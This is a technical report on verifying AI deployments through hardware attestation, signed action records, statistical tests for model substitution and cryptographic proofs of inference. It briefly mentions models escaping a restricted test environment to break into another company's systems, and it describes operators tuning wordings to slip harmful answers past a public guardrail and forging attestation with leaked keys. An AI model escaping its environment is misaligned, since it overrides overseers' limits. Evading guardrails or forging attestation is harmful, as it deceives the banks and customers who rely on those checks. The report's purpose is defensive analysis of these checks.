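Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, which had to run the model on a CPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with its weights quantized to 4 bits so that it would fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers. They then repeated the tests outside the enclave:

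| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper gives this figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the CPU without an enclave and the GPU. Writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, would take nearly three hours in the enclave and about a minute and a half on the GPU.

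Most of this cost comes from using a CPU. The enclave reduced speed by only 10%, though it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. That estimate may be too high, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of only a few per cent on such GPUs with well-tuned software. So cost is unlikely to remain a serious objection to attested audits.

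The enclave didn't noticeably affect the scores either. With 500 questions, chance can easily move an MMLU score by two percentage points, so the first two columns are effectively equal. The GPU scored higher because it used full-precision weights and a different limit on input length. This gap is a reason for caution about the first step of the scheme, because a customer who used the full model would be relying on a score from a measurably weaker one.

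Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which designs the enclaves and runs the data centre. A developer could repeat the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers and let each customer choose which result to believe. But the weights and the secret questions would then be in several TEEs, and an attacker who broke any one of them could steal both.

### Attesting other properties of a model

Developers also publish claims about how they trained a model and what data they used. These appear in model cards, which describe a model's training, accuracy and limitations, and in datasheets, which describe datasets. Customers normally have to trust the developer's claims. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) proposed running the training or the test inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the inputs to the result. They call this *property attestation*. They also proposed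 an "inference card", which links one answer to the model and input that produced it.

A TEE can't measure everything on such a card, such as where the developer got a dataset, even though it can hash the dataset itself. Laminator therefore has two roots of trust. The chip manufacturer vouches for the TEE, and outside certifiers vouch for facts that computation can't establish.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing one is slow. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to train a simple statistical model for one pass through about 260,000 records and prove that it had done so. A large language model requires far more computation.

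Laminator used Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects one program at a time, and required all the data to be inside the TEE. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100. Training datasets are often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them. The host could therefore alter a record after the program measured the dataset but before it used that record.

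The obvious solution is to hash each record on reading it, but training programs read records in random order. A chain of hashes like the one in a TPM register would then give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × h(record 3) × …

The program multiplies the records' hashes and keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a very large prime number. If three records hash to 12, 35 and 8 and the prime is 97, the product is 3,360 and the remainder is 62, regardless of the order in which the hashes are multiplied. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host can't supply record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

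Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but measuring data on disk can add much more. When they calculated statistics for BookCorpus, a large collection of text from novels, the measurement added about four seconds to a 339-minute job with the dataset in protected memory. With the dataset on disk, it lengthened the job from 332 minutes to 577. The slow step is multiplying very large numbers once per record, which adds a smaller share of the total time when the computation on each record is heavy.

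For an evaluation, PAL\*M signs a hash of the score as well as hashes of the model and test data, which closes the gap in the pseudocode for Attestable Audits. It can also sign a hash of the whole conversation leading up to an answer. The bank would want this from an agent, because a payment request depends on everything the agent has read before making it. A customer can also combine separate statements, for example to show that a developer fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, that this model achieved a certain score, and that it wrote a particular answer.

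### Proving that a guardrail ran

An audit result applies to one version of a model, while a guardrail can screen every answer regardless of which model wrote it. But an operator could advertise a guardrail and leave it switched off, and anyone relying on it, such as a bank, wouldn't notice. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) aims to let operators prove that a particular guardrail ran before an answer went out.

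The operator puts the guardrail inside a *wrapper*, a program that handles all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The code of both is public. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up, and only then does the operator load the agent, with its system prompt. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the operator can keep it secret. When the agent gives an answer r to an input x, the wrapper computes

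d = Hash(x, r)

and the TEE signs d together with the wrapper's measurement. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the input and answer, and compares both results with the signed values.

This works better for a person chatting with an agent than for the bank. The bank sees the payment request, r, but usually not the customer's instruction to the agent, x. The operator could disclose the instruction or have the wrapper sign Hash(r) alone, which Jin and colleagues allow. The formula also contains no challenge from the bank, so an operator could replay an old request with its proof.

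Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The verification program detected every change. These tests show that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but they did not include attempts to get a harmful answer past a guardrail that was running correctly.

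The enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25–38% slower. An average answer to a ToxicChat prompt took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, not counting the time the guardrail took. Producing the attestation added 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that could run the agent, because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory. That is about $140 a month, which a payments firm could easily afford.

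The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model that judged whether text was safe, Llama Guard 3, both ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper contacted them over the internet. The wrapper can check that it has reached the right company's service, but the company could still answer with a different model. The attestation therefore covers the code that calls the safety model but not the safety model's weights. An operator could avoid this by running the safety model on a confidential GPU and measuring its weights.

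Even a genuine guardrail makes mistakes. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 of every 100 unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and the other 46 would have passed with a valid proof. About four in ten of its warnings were for harmless items. The second guardrail in the study, a fact-checking program called Loki, missed 19 of every 100 false claims and rejected 39 of every 100 true ones. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that a proof of guardrail "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety".

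Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can run a private copy, try different wordings until a harmful answer passes, and then build those wordings into the secret part of the agent. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. Executable code loaded as part of the agent might also bypass the guardrail from inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts and similar text.

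The proof is more useful when the guardrail applies a fixed rule. Suppose the wrapper refuses any payment above £10,000. The bank can read that rule in the public code, and the rule has no error rate, although the agent could still send £9,000 to the wrong person. But the bank could enforce a spending limit like this itself, as South and colleagues recommend. The proof is most useful when the rule concerns something the bank can't see, such as which websites the agent may read before it makes a payment.

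### Signing a record of the agent's actions

Suppose a customer disputes the £40,000 payment three months later. The bank would want to know which tools the agent called beforehand, under which rules, and with whose permission. The operator's ordinary logs might contain all of this, but the operator can edit them.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for records that the operator can't quietly edit. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026 and has contributed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the contribution on 25 August and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, as co-developers.

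TRACE combines existing standards. The record itself is an Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed statements about a device or program. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the download page for the software, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Content in the sample | Standard or source |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name of the payments agent | SPIFFE |
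| Model | Provider, model name, version, hash of the weights | AI bill of materials, a list of a model's components |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules; whether the system enforces them | TRACE's own field |
| Data class | "Confidential" | TRACE's own field |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls; number of calls | MCP or A2A, protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other |
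| Build | Who built the software, its hash and its SLSA level | SLSA |
| Appraisal | The verifier's name and its result | EAR, a draft format for attestation results |
| Log entry | Link to a public register | SCITT, a draft design for transparency logs |

The record also contains a public key. The agent could show the bank that the record belongs to it by signing a fresh challenge with the matching private key.

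One signature covers all these fields, but the evidence behind them varies. The runtime measurement comes from the chip. The tool transcript comes from software inside the TEE, so it is as reliable as that software. A person decides whether the data are "confidential", and hardware can't check that decision. The sample also includes a hash of the weights of Anthropic's Claude. An operator using Claude over the internet wouldn't have the weights, so it would have to get the hash from Anthropic and couldn't confirm it.

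The record contains only a hash of the tool calls and a count of them, which is three in the sample. In a dispute, the operator would have to produce the full transcript, and the bank would check it against the hash, which would reveal any changes. The operator could still claim to have lost the transcript.

OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that companies can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". This claim is too strong, because the reference software enforces its rules when an agent calls a tool through MCP. If an agent finds another way to act, the transcript may not include it. OPAQUE supports its case with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. But by OPAQUE's own account, the models found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment, which a record of expected tool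 calls could miss.

Most public claims about TRACE come from companies that sell the hardware or software it needs. The case for work in this area has some outside support from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Its draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* notes that attestation at launch has become standard in confidential computing, while continuous attestation of a running system "remains largely undefined". However, the draft doesn't show that TRACE's records are sound.

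The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, according to the Linux Foundation. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many operators use it. PyPI labels version 0.1 a developer preview and warns that later versions may break compatibility. The sample record's issue time is in June 2025, a year before the date in its log entry, so a verifier that checked the record's age should reject it.

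Reports also conflict on who is hosting the technical work. The Linux Foundation, OPAQUE and TII (2026) announced that CoSAI, the industry group that published the guidance on signing models, would host it. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) repeated this, as did Infosecurity Magazine (2026), which corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements. Nobody disputes that the Linux Foundation governs the project.

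### Recording who authorised an action

The sample TRACE record has no field for the person who authorised a payment or for the result of the agent's action. Sokolov's *action evidence package* includes both. It is a signed record of an action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. Each entry links to the one before, so later changes are detectable.

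Sokolov compares the package to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and hardware attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. The logbook explains what the crew did and why, but investigators have to trust the crew. The security chip signs the hash of the recorded outcome, which links the package to the hardware attestation.

A reviewer would get two verdicts on each action. The first, from the package, is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". The second, from the attestation, is "attested" if the measurements match, "contested" if they don't, and "expired" if the evidence is too old. If the disputed payment was authorised but contested, the customer's permission would be valid, but the agent's machine would not have been in its approved state.

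Sokolov has tested the design only on a software TPM. The action in his synthetic package was always authorised, so he tried only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts. TRACE is further along in hardware support, since its first version supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the NVIDIA H100. The two designs could be used together, with an action evidence package supplying the authorisation and outcome that the TRACE record leaves out.

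Neither kind of record lets the bank reproduce the agent's decision. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so an investigator who gave the same model the same input might get a different payment request. Sokolov notes that the record would also need to include the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator at the start of the answer. Even then, rounding differences between machines could change the answer, as they can change a quantized file.

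## Checking a model's identity from its outputs

Attestation only works if the machine's owner installs suitable hardware and agrees to use it. Many operators rent their agent's model over the internet from a provider, which may not offer attestation. Some researchers therefore try to identify a model from the text it returns. The tester needs only an ordinary customer account, so the provider doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the test. A bank that deals with such an agent could ask the operator which provider it uses and open an account there to run the test.

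*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes *model substitution*, in which a provider advertises and charges for one model but answers with another, which might be smaller, quantized, fine-tuned or from a different developer. The provider might do this to save money or to move requests off a busy machine. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and appear in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints the audit examined (the addresses to which customers send requests), 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity.

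### What a statistical test has to do

Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the tester needs a batch of them, and starts from the *null hypothesis* that the provider is honest:

P<sub>actual</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>spec</sub>(y | x) for every prompt x

Here P<sub>spec</sub> is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P<sub>actual</sub> is the probability that the service gives it. The tester rejects the hypothesis if an honest service would be very unlikely to give the observed answers. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance of flagging an honest service, and *power* is the chance of flagging a dishonest one. A test that flags 5% of services at random has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 5%, so it can't distinguish honest services from dishonest ones.

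Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing, an established method, had trouble detecting a quantized copy that wrote a fifth of the answers. Other methods also had trouble with quantized copies. Programs trained to tell an original model's text from an 8-bit copy's were right about half the time. When asked what they were, models usually gave only a family name and a developer. Comparing answers word for word didn't work either. Even with random sampling switched off, commercial services never exactly matched a local copy of the same model across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in software and rounding.

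Token probabilities, which some services return with the text, gave a stronger signal. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not return them.

### How honest settings hide a substitution

Suppose a provider sends 10% of its requests to a cheaper model, and the bank's auditor makes 200 requests. About 20 of the answers will come from the cheaper model, although the number could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. The auditor doesn't know which ones they are. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can change the 200 answers as a whole more than the 20 substitutions do.

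One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Suppose a model writes a 30-word answer, choosing each word from one common and one rare option. At temperature 1, it picks the rare word 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5, both probabilities are squared and rescaled, so the rare word's share falls to about 6%. An auditor who assumes 0.5 will expect about two rare words, but an honest provider using temperature 1 will return about six.

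The auditor can score each answer by how many standard deviations its number of rare words is above the expected number:

| Answer | Rare words | Score if the auditor assumes 0.5 | Score if the auditor assumes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest answer at temperature 1 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Answer from another model | 14 | 9.5 | 3.7 |

With a cutoff of 3, the auditor would flag both answers if it used the wrong temperature, but only the other model's answer if it used the right one. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature, the auditor has to estimate it from the answers.

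Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test around this idea. The auditor runs the advertised model on a local machine and has it calculate how surprising it finds each token of each answer. (A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability.) The score of an answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the total

The auditor calculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, because they shift the whole batch's scores together. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

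If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest batch of 200 would contain about 0.3 answers scoring above 3. Real honest batches can contain more, because changing the temperature can't fully offset some settings, such as a default system prompt or a penalty for repeating words. The auditor therefore runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that no more than 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the published tests, the threshold was between 5 and 8. With a threshold of 7, the auditor flags a service only if at least eight answers score above 3, so about eight of the 20 substituted answers have to score that high.

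### What API-TAIL detected

Mei and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. They also collected answers from six substitute models. In total, they gathered 143,955 responses for under $30. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400, which gave 16 combinations of model, answer length and substitute.

At a 10% substitution rate with 200 requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the median was 99%. The table shows the results for the main substitute in each group, which was the previous release of Qwen or a cheaper model from the Gemma family:

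| Advertised model and answer length | Power at 5% substituted, 200 requests | Power at 10%, 200 requests | Power at 10%, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 9% | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, long | 19% | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, long | 95% | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

Models from another family were easier to detect. The test failed almost completely in one case, when Qwen's previous release came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers. Power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The test usually detected the same release from another provider when 10% of the answers were substituted, so the result depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

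Two earlier tests, Model Equality Testing and a rank-based test called RUT, had no power on short answers with 200 requests and 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and required them to tolerate the same range of honest settings as API-TAIL, which favours API-TAIL because it was designed for that range. On Qwen, they also ran a version of Model Equality Testing closer to the original, and it again detected nothing.

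These results come from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed the test. The honest answers came from real services, but Mei and colleagues simulated the dishonest ones by mixing answers from a substitute model with genuine ones, so the study doesn't show how well the test would catch a real provider that substitutes models.

False alarms also depend on which configurations the auditor counts as legitimate. If these had excluded the penalty settings, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of short-answer audits. With the settings included, 23 of the 26 honest endpoints had false-alarm rates below 1% for both answer lengths.

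The set also includes some quantized versions, so a service could pass while running a 4-bit copy that a hash would reject. An endpoint that adds its own system prompt failed the test in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The bank might want to know about this prompt, since it is part of the configuration, but the prompt doesn't mean that the provider has substituted the model, so the auditor would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

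The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate the scores. An outsider can therefore test a service that offers Qwen or Gemma, but not one that offers a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

### Testing the reasoning summary

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could also cover closed models, but the test needs the provider's help beforehand. Several reasoning models now return a short summary of their reasoning with each answer. The method, SUMMARK, puts a hidden statistical mark in this summary and leaves the answer unchanged.

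During setup, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a different list of words for each model. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes it use the words on its list more often in summaries. When a summary arrives, the auditor counts the listed words, adjusts for the summary's length and compares the result with a threshold for the claimed model. Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 45 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary of that length with only 25 would be four standard deviations below the average. The auditor could also check the summary against the lists for other enrolled models to find which one probably wrote it.

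Zhang and colleagues report that their method reliably detects substitutes from another model family or of another size. They treat quantized copies as the same model, as API-TAIL does in part, and acknowledge that the method has clear limits against deliberate forgery. The result also applies only to the summary, so if a service produces summaries and answers separately, the test doesn't establish which model wrote the answer. A payment request would normally reach the bank without a summary, so the operator would have to supply one.

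### Signed responses

A cooperative provider could sign its responses. Guan's proposal, AEX, adds a signature to the responses of existing AI services without changing the rest of the message. The provider puts the request and the response into a standard layout, hashes each and signs the hashes. The customer can supply a nonce. If the response arrives in pieces, the provider chains their hashes as a TPM chains measurements, so the customer can detect a missing, added or reordered piece.

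This is useful when a customer buys a model through a reseller. If the reseller claimed to pass requests to a well-known developer but used another model, it couldn't produce that developer's signature on the answer. Resellers can have good reasons to alter messages, for example to remove personal data, so AEX lets trusted ones sign a record of each change.

The signature does not prove which weights or hardware the provider used. Guan says it also doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt or retrieved material, or that a reseller's permitted changes were correct or necessary. The customer might not be able to see every version from before those changes. Like the signed answers in Sharif's chain, AEX can't reveal a substitution by the provider itself. Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations.

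Under SVIP, which Guan mentions as an alternative, the provider must reveal evidence from inside the model. A cryptographic proof is stronger because it shows that particular weights produced the answer.

### Proving the computation

In a cryptographic *proof of inference*, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without necessarily revealing them. With each answer, it then includes a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge version also keeps the weights secret. The bank doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer, but it still needs someone to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the approved model.

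A large model's calculation consists mostly of sums of products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how a method called *sumcheck* verifies such a sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose the provider claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The formula

g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check then has three steps:

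1. The provider adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 8 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 8 + x is 12. The provider sends g(4, y), which is −1 + 14y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives −1 and 13, which add up to 12.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, for which −1 + 14y is 139. The verifier then checks this single value of g against the provider's commitment.

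A sum of four terms takes two rounds, and a sum of a million takes about 20. If the provider claimed 18 instead, it would have to send a false formula in the first step and adjust the later ones to match. The last value would almost certainly be wrong, because real systems choose the random numbers from an enormous range. Other techniques handle the steps that aren't sums, and a hash can replace the verifier's random choices so that nobody has to exchange messages.

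Proofs have become much faster. Xia and colleagues collected the published figures for zkLLM, a research system from 2024, and for Attestable, a company that has reported its results only in a blog post. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another system. The hardware and the strength of the guarantees differ, so the speeds give only a rough comparison:

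| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 | About 110 | About 19 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB |

Proving an output still takes far more computation than ordinary use of a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the same model normally. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, so each batch takes nearly four minutes. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, or 92.5 seconds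 and 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A bank could easily accept this for a £40,000 payment, but a provider couldn't add a minute and a half to every chat message.

The proofs also cover less than a payment agent needs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and an agent may read far more before making a payment. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. Solberg adds that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including random token choices, and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs gradually leak the weights, so Solberg intends it for open models.

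Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary arithmetic varies between machines. The provider would have to serve that version. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard exams, so the loss of quality seems small. An auditor would still need to test and approve the whole-number version separately.

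Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals those along selected paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM at only 48 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the speed advantage depends on the setup, but it is very large in both cases. A sampled proof gives less certainty about any one answer, so it is better suited to repeated checks of the same provider than to verifying an answer on which a single large payment depends.

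FlashProve is still a research prototype. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

### Outside tests compared with attestation

An outside test can check a provider that refuses to attest or has no suitable hardware, and it doesn't rely on a chip manufacturer's honesty. An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a consumer group or a journalist could afford to test every provider of a popular open model and publish the results.

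But such a test covers a batch of answers, so a service that passes might still have used another model for the payment request the bank has received. Attestation can tie that request to exact weights and settings, even for a closed model if the developer supplies the reference values.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably audit a provider determined to avoid detection, and that TEEs offered the most robust solution. When they ran Llama 3 8B on an H100, attestation-capable hardware reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64. They considered adoption the main obstacle because providers have to install the hardware and publish measurements that outsiders can check. The later API-TAIL handles legitimate differences between providers better than the methods they examined. However, its tests used simulated substitutions, which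 don't address the concern about determined providers, so the bank should ask for attestation where available and use outside tests for providers that don't offer it.

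## Whether the hardware can be trusted

Attestation is stronger evidence than an outside test only if nobody can make a machine produce a false report. Chip manufacturers promise protection against only some adversaries, so the bank has to ask who might want to deceive it and how close that person can get to the machine.

### Three kinds of adversary

If an intruder breaks into the operator's software over the internet and changes the approved image, the bank's check would catch the change after the next restart. The check could miss an attack on a running program, but the intruder still could not easily reach the keys in the chip.

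A cloud administrator controls the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software. Manufacturers designed confidential VMs mainly to keep this person out.

The owner of the machine can do everything an administrator can, and can also open the case, attach equipment and work undisturbed for weeks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt memory to defeat passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips offline, but do not aim to stop active tampering with the hardware.

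This exclusion suits a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. The hospital worries about hackers and other tenants, while the cloud company guards the building and would lose far more from cheating than it could gain. In AI oversight, the party being checked often owns the machine. For example, a regulator might want proof that a developer runs only an approved model in its own data centre, where the developer owns the servers, employs the guards and might profit from a false report. Manufacturers offer the least protection in this case. The bank may face either situation, depending on whether the agent's operator rents or owns its servers.

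### What researchers have broken

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from current Intel and AMD servers and undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation. The attacker needs physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the core of the machine's operating system. This requirement may stop a thief, but not the machine's owner, who already controls the operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

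In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they could extract the root key from first-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors with software alone. The attack requires full control of the host, which a cloud administrator may have, but not physical access to the machine. Confidential VMs are supposed to resist this kind of attack. The result covers only one generation of chips.

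Shen and Qin also write that on Intel's system the TEE.fail attack yields a key that certifies attestation reports, while on AMD's it exposes secrets inside the confidential VM. Those secrets could include the session key that the loader uses to talk to the bank. With that key, the owner could send payment requests from another program over a connection that has a genuine attestation report.

### What the manufacturers promise

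Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 server processors as affected, and states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for such physical attacks. Responding to two earlier attacks of this kind, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers. It advised relying parties to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

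AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for this reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to another physical attack. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a flaw that the company also considers outside its threat model.

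NVIDIA's position is less clear. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* mentions advisories from Intel and AMD but none from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's GPUs inherit the weaknesses of the confidential VM they are paired with. According to the TEE.fail researchers, an attacker with stolen attestation keys could run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage of the software-only attack as a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. Shen and Qin quote AMD as saying that the second stage requires no action because it depends on the first. This should reassure a customer whose cloud provider keeps its firmware up to date, but it offers little assurance to a regulator checking a machine's owner, because the owner can choose not to install the update.

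The manufacturers are entitled to limit what they promise, but their marketing can obscure those limits. Wombatech (2025) reports that all three promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. It quotes the security researcher HD Moore, who says customers may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope.

### What a leaked key can do

If an intruder takes over one server, the bank can't trust that server until its operator repairs it. A leaked attestation key is worse because whoever has it can sign any number of false reports on any computer until verifiers stop accepting the key.

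In the earlier two-digit example, the bank expected the report data to be 93. A fraudster with a leaked key could run a cheaper model on an ordinary computer, calculate 93 from the approved hashes and sign it. The bank's challenge wouldn't expose him, because the report would be new. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, says the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

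A leaked key can also make older evidence unreliable, because anyone who has the key can backdate a report. An auditor could then safely rely only on reports that a transparency log had recorded before the leak.

One limit on forgery is that the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to a particular chip, so all reports forged with one key carry the same chip's identifier. A bank that saw thousands of unrelated agents apparently running on one processor would have reason to investigate. But an owner with fifty servers might extract fifty keys and spread the false reports among them.

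AMD's design limits the damage from ordinary flaws. A firmware component has a security version number from 0 to 255, and the chip derives its signing key by hashing a permanent root secret repeatedly, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 250 gets the value after 5 hashes and version 249 gets the value after 6. Someone who steals the value for 249 can hash it once more to get the value for 248, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for 250, so verifiers can reject the older versions after a fix. When a flaw was found in how its processors load low-level code, AMD released an update that customers' virtual machines could confirm through the attestation report.

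Anyone who steals a chip's root secret can compute every value in the chain, including those for firmware versions that AMD has not released yet. The version number in that chip's reports can then no longer be trusted, and a firmware update can't fix this.

### Who revokes a key

The manufacturer certifies the chip's key, so it is also the one that revokes it, by adding the certificate to a signed list. Verifiers download the list and reject any attestation report that depends on that certificate. But someone first has to discover that the key has leaked and convince the manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) warns that the manufacturer may take time to act on a reported leak. In 2022, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

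Revocation works much better against theft than against a dishonest owner. An honest operator whose key has leaked has good reason to report it, but an owner who extracted the key to deceive the bank does not, and perhaps nobody else knows about the extraction.

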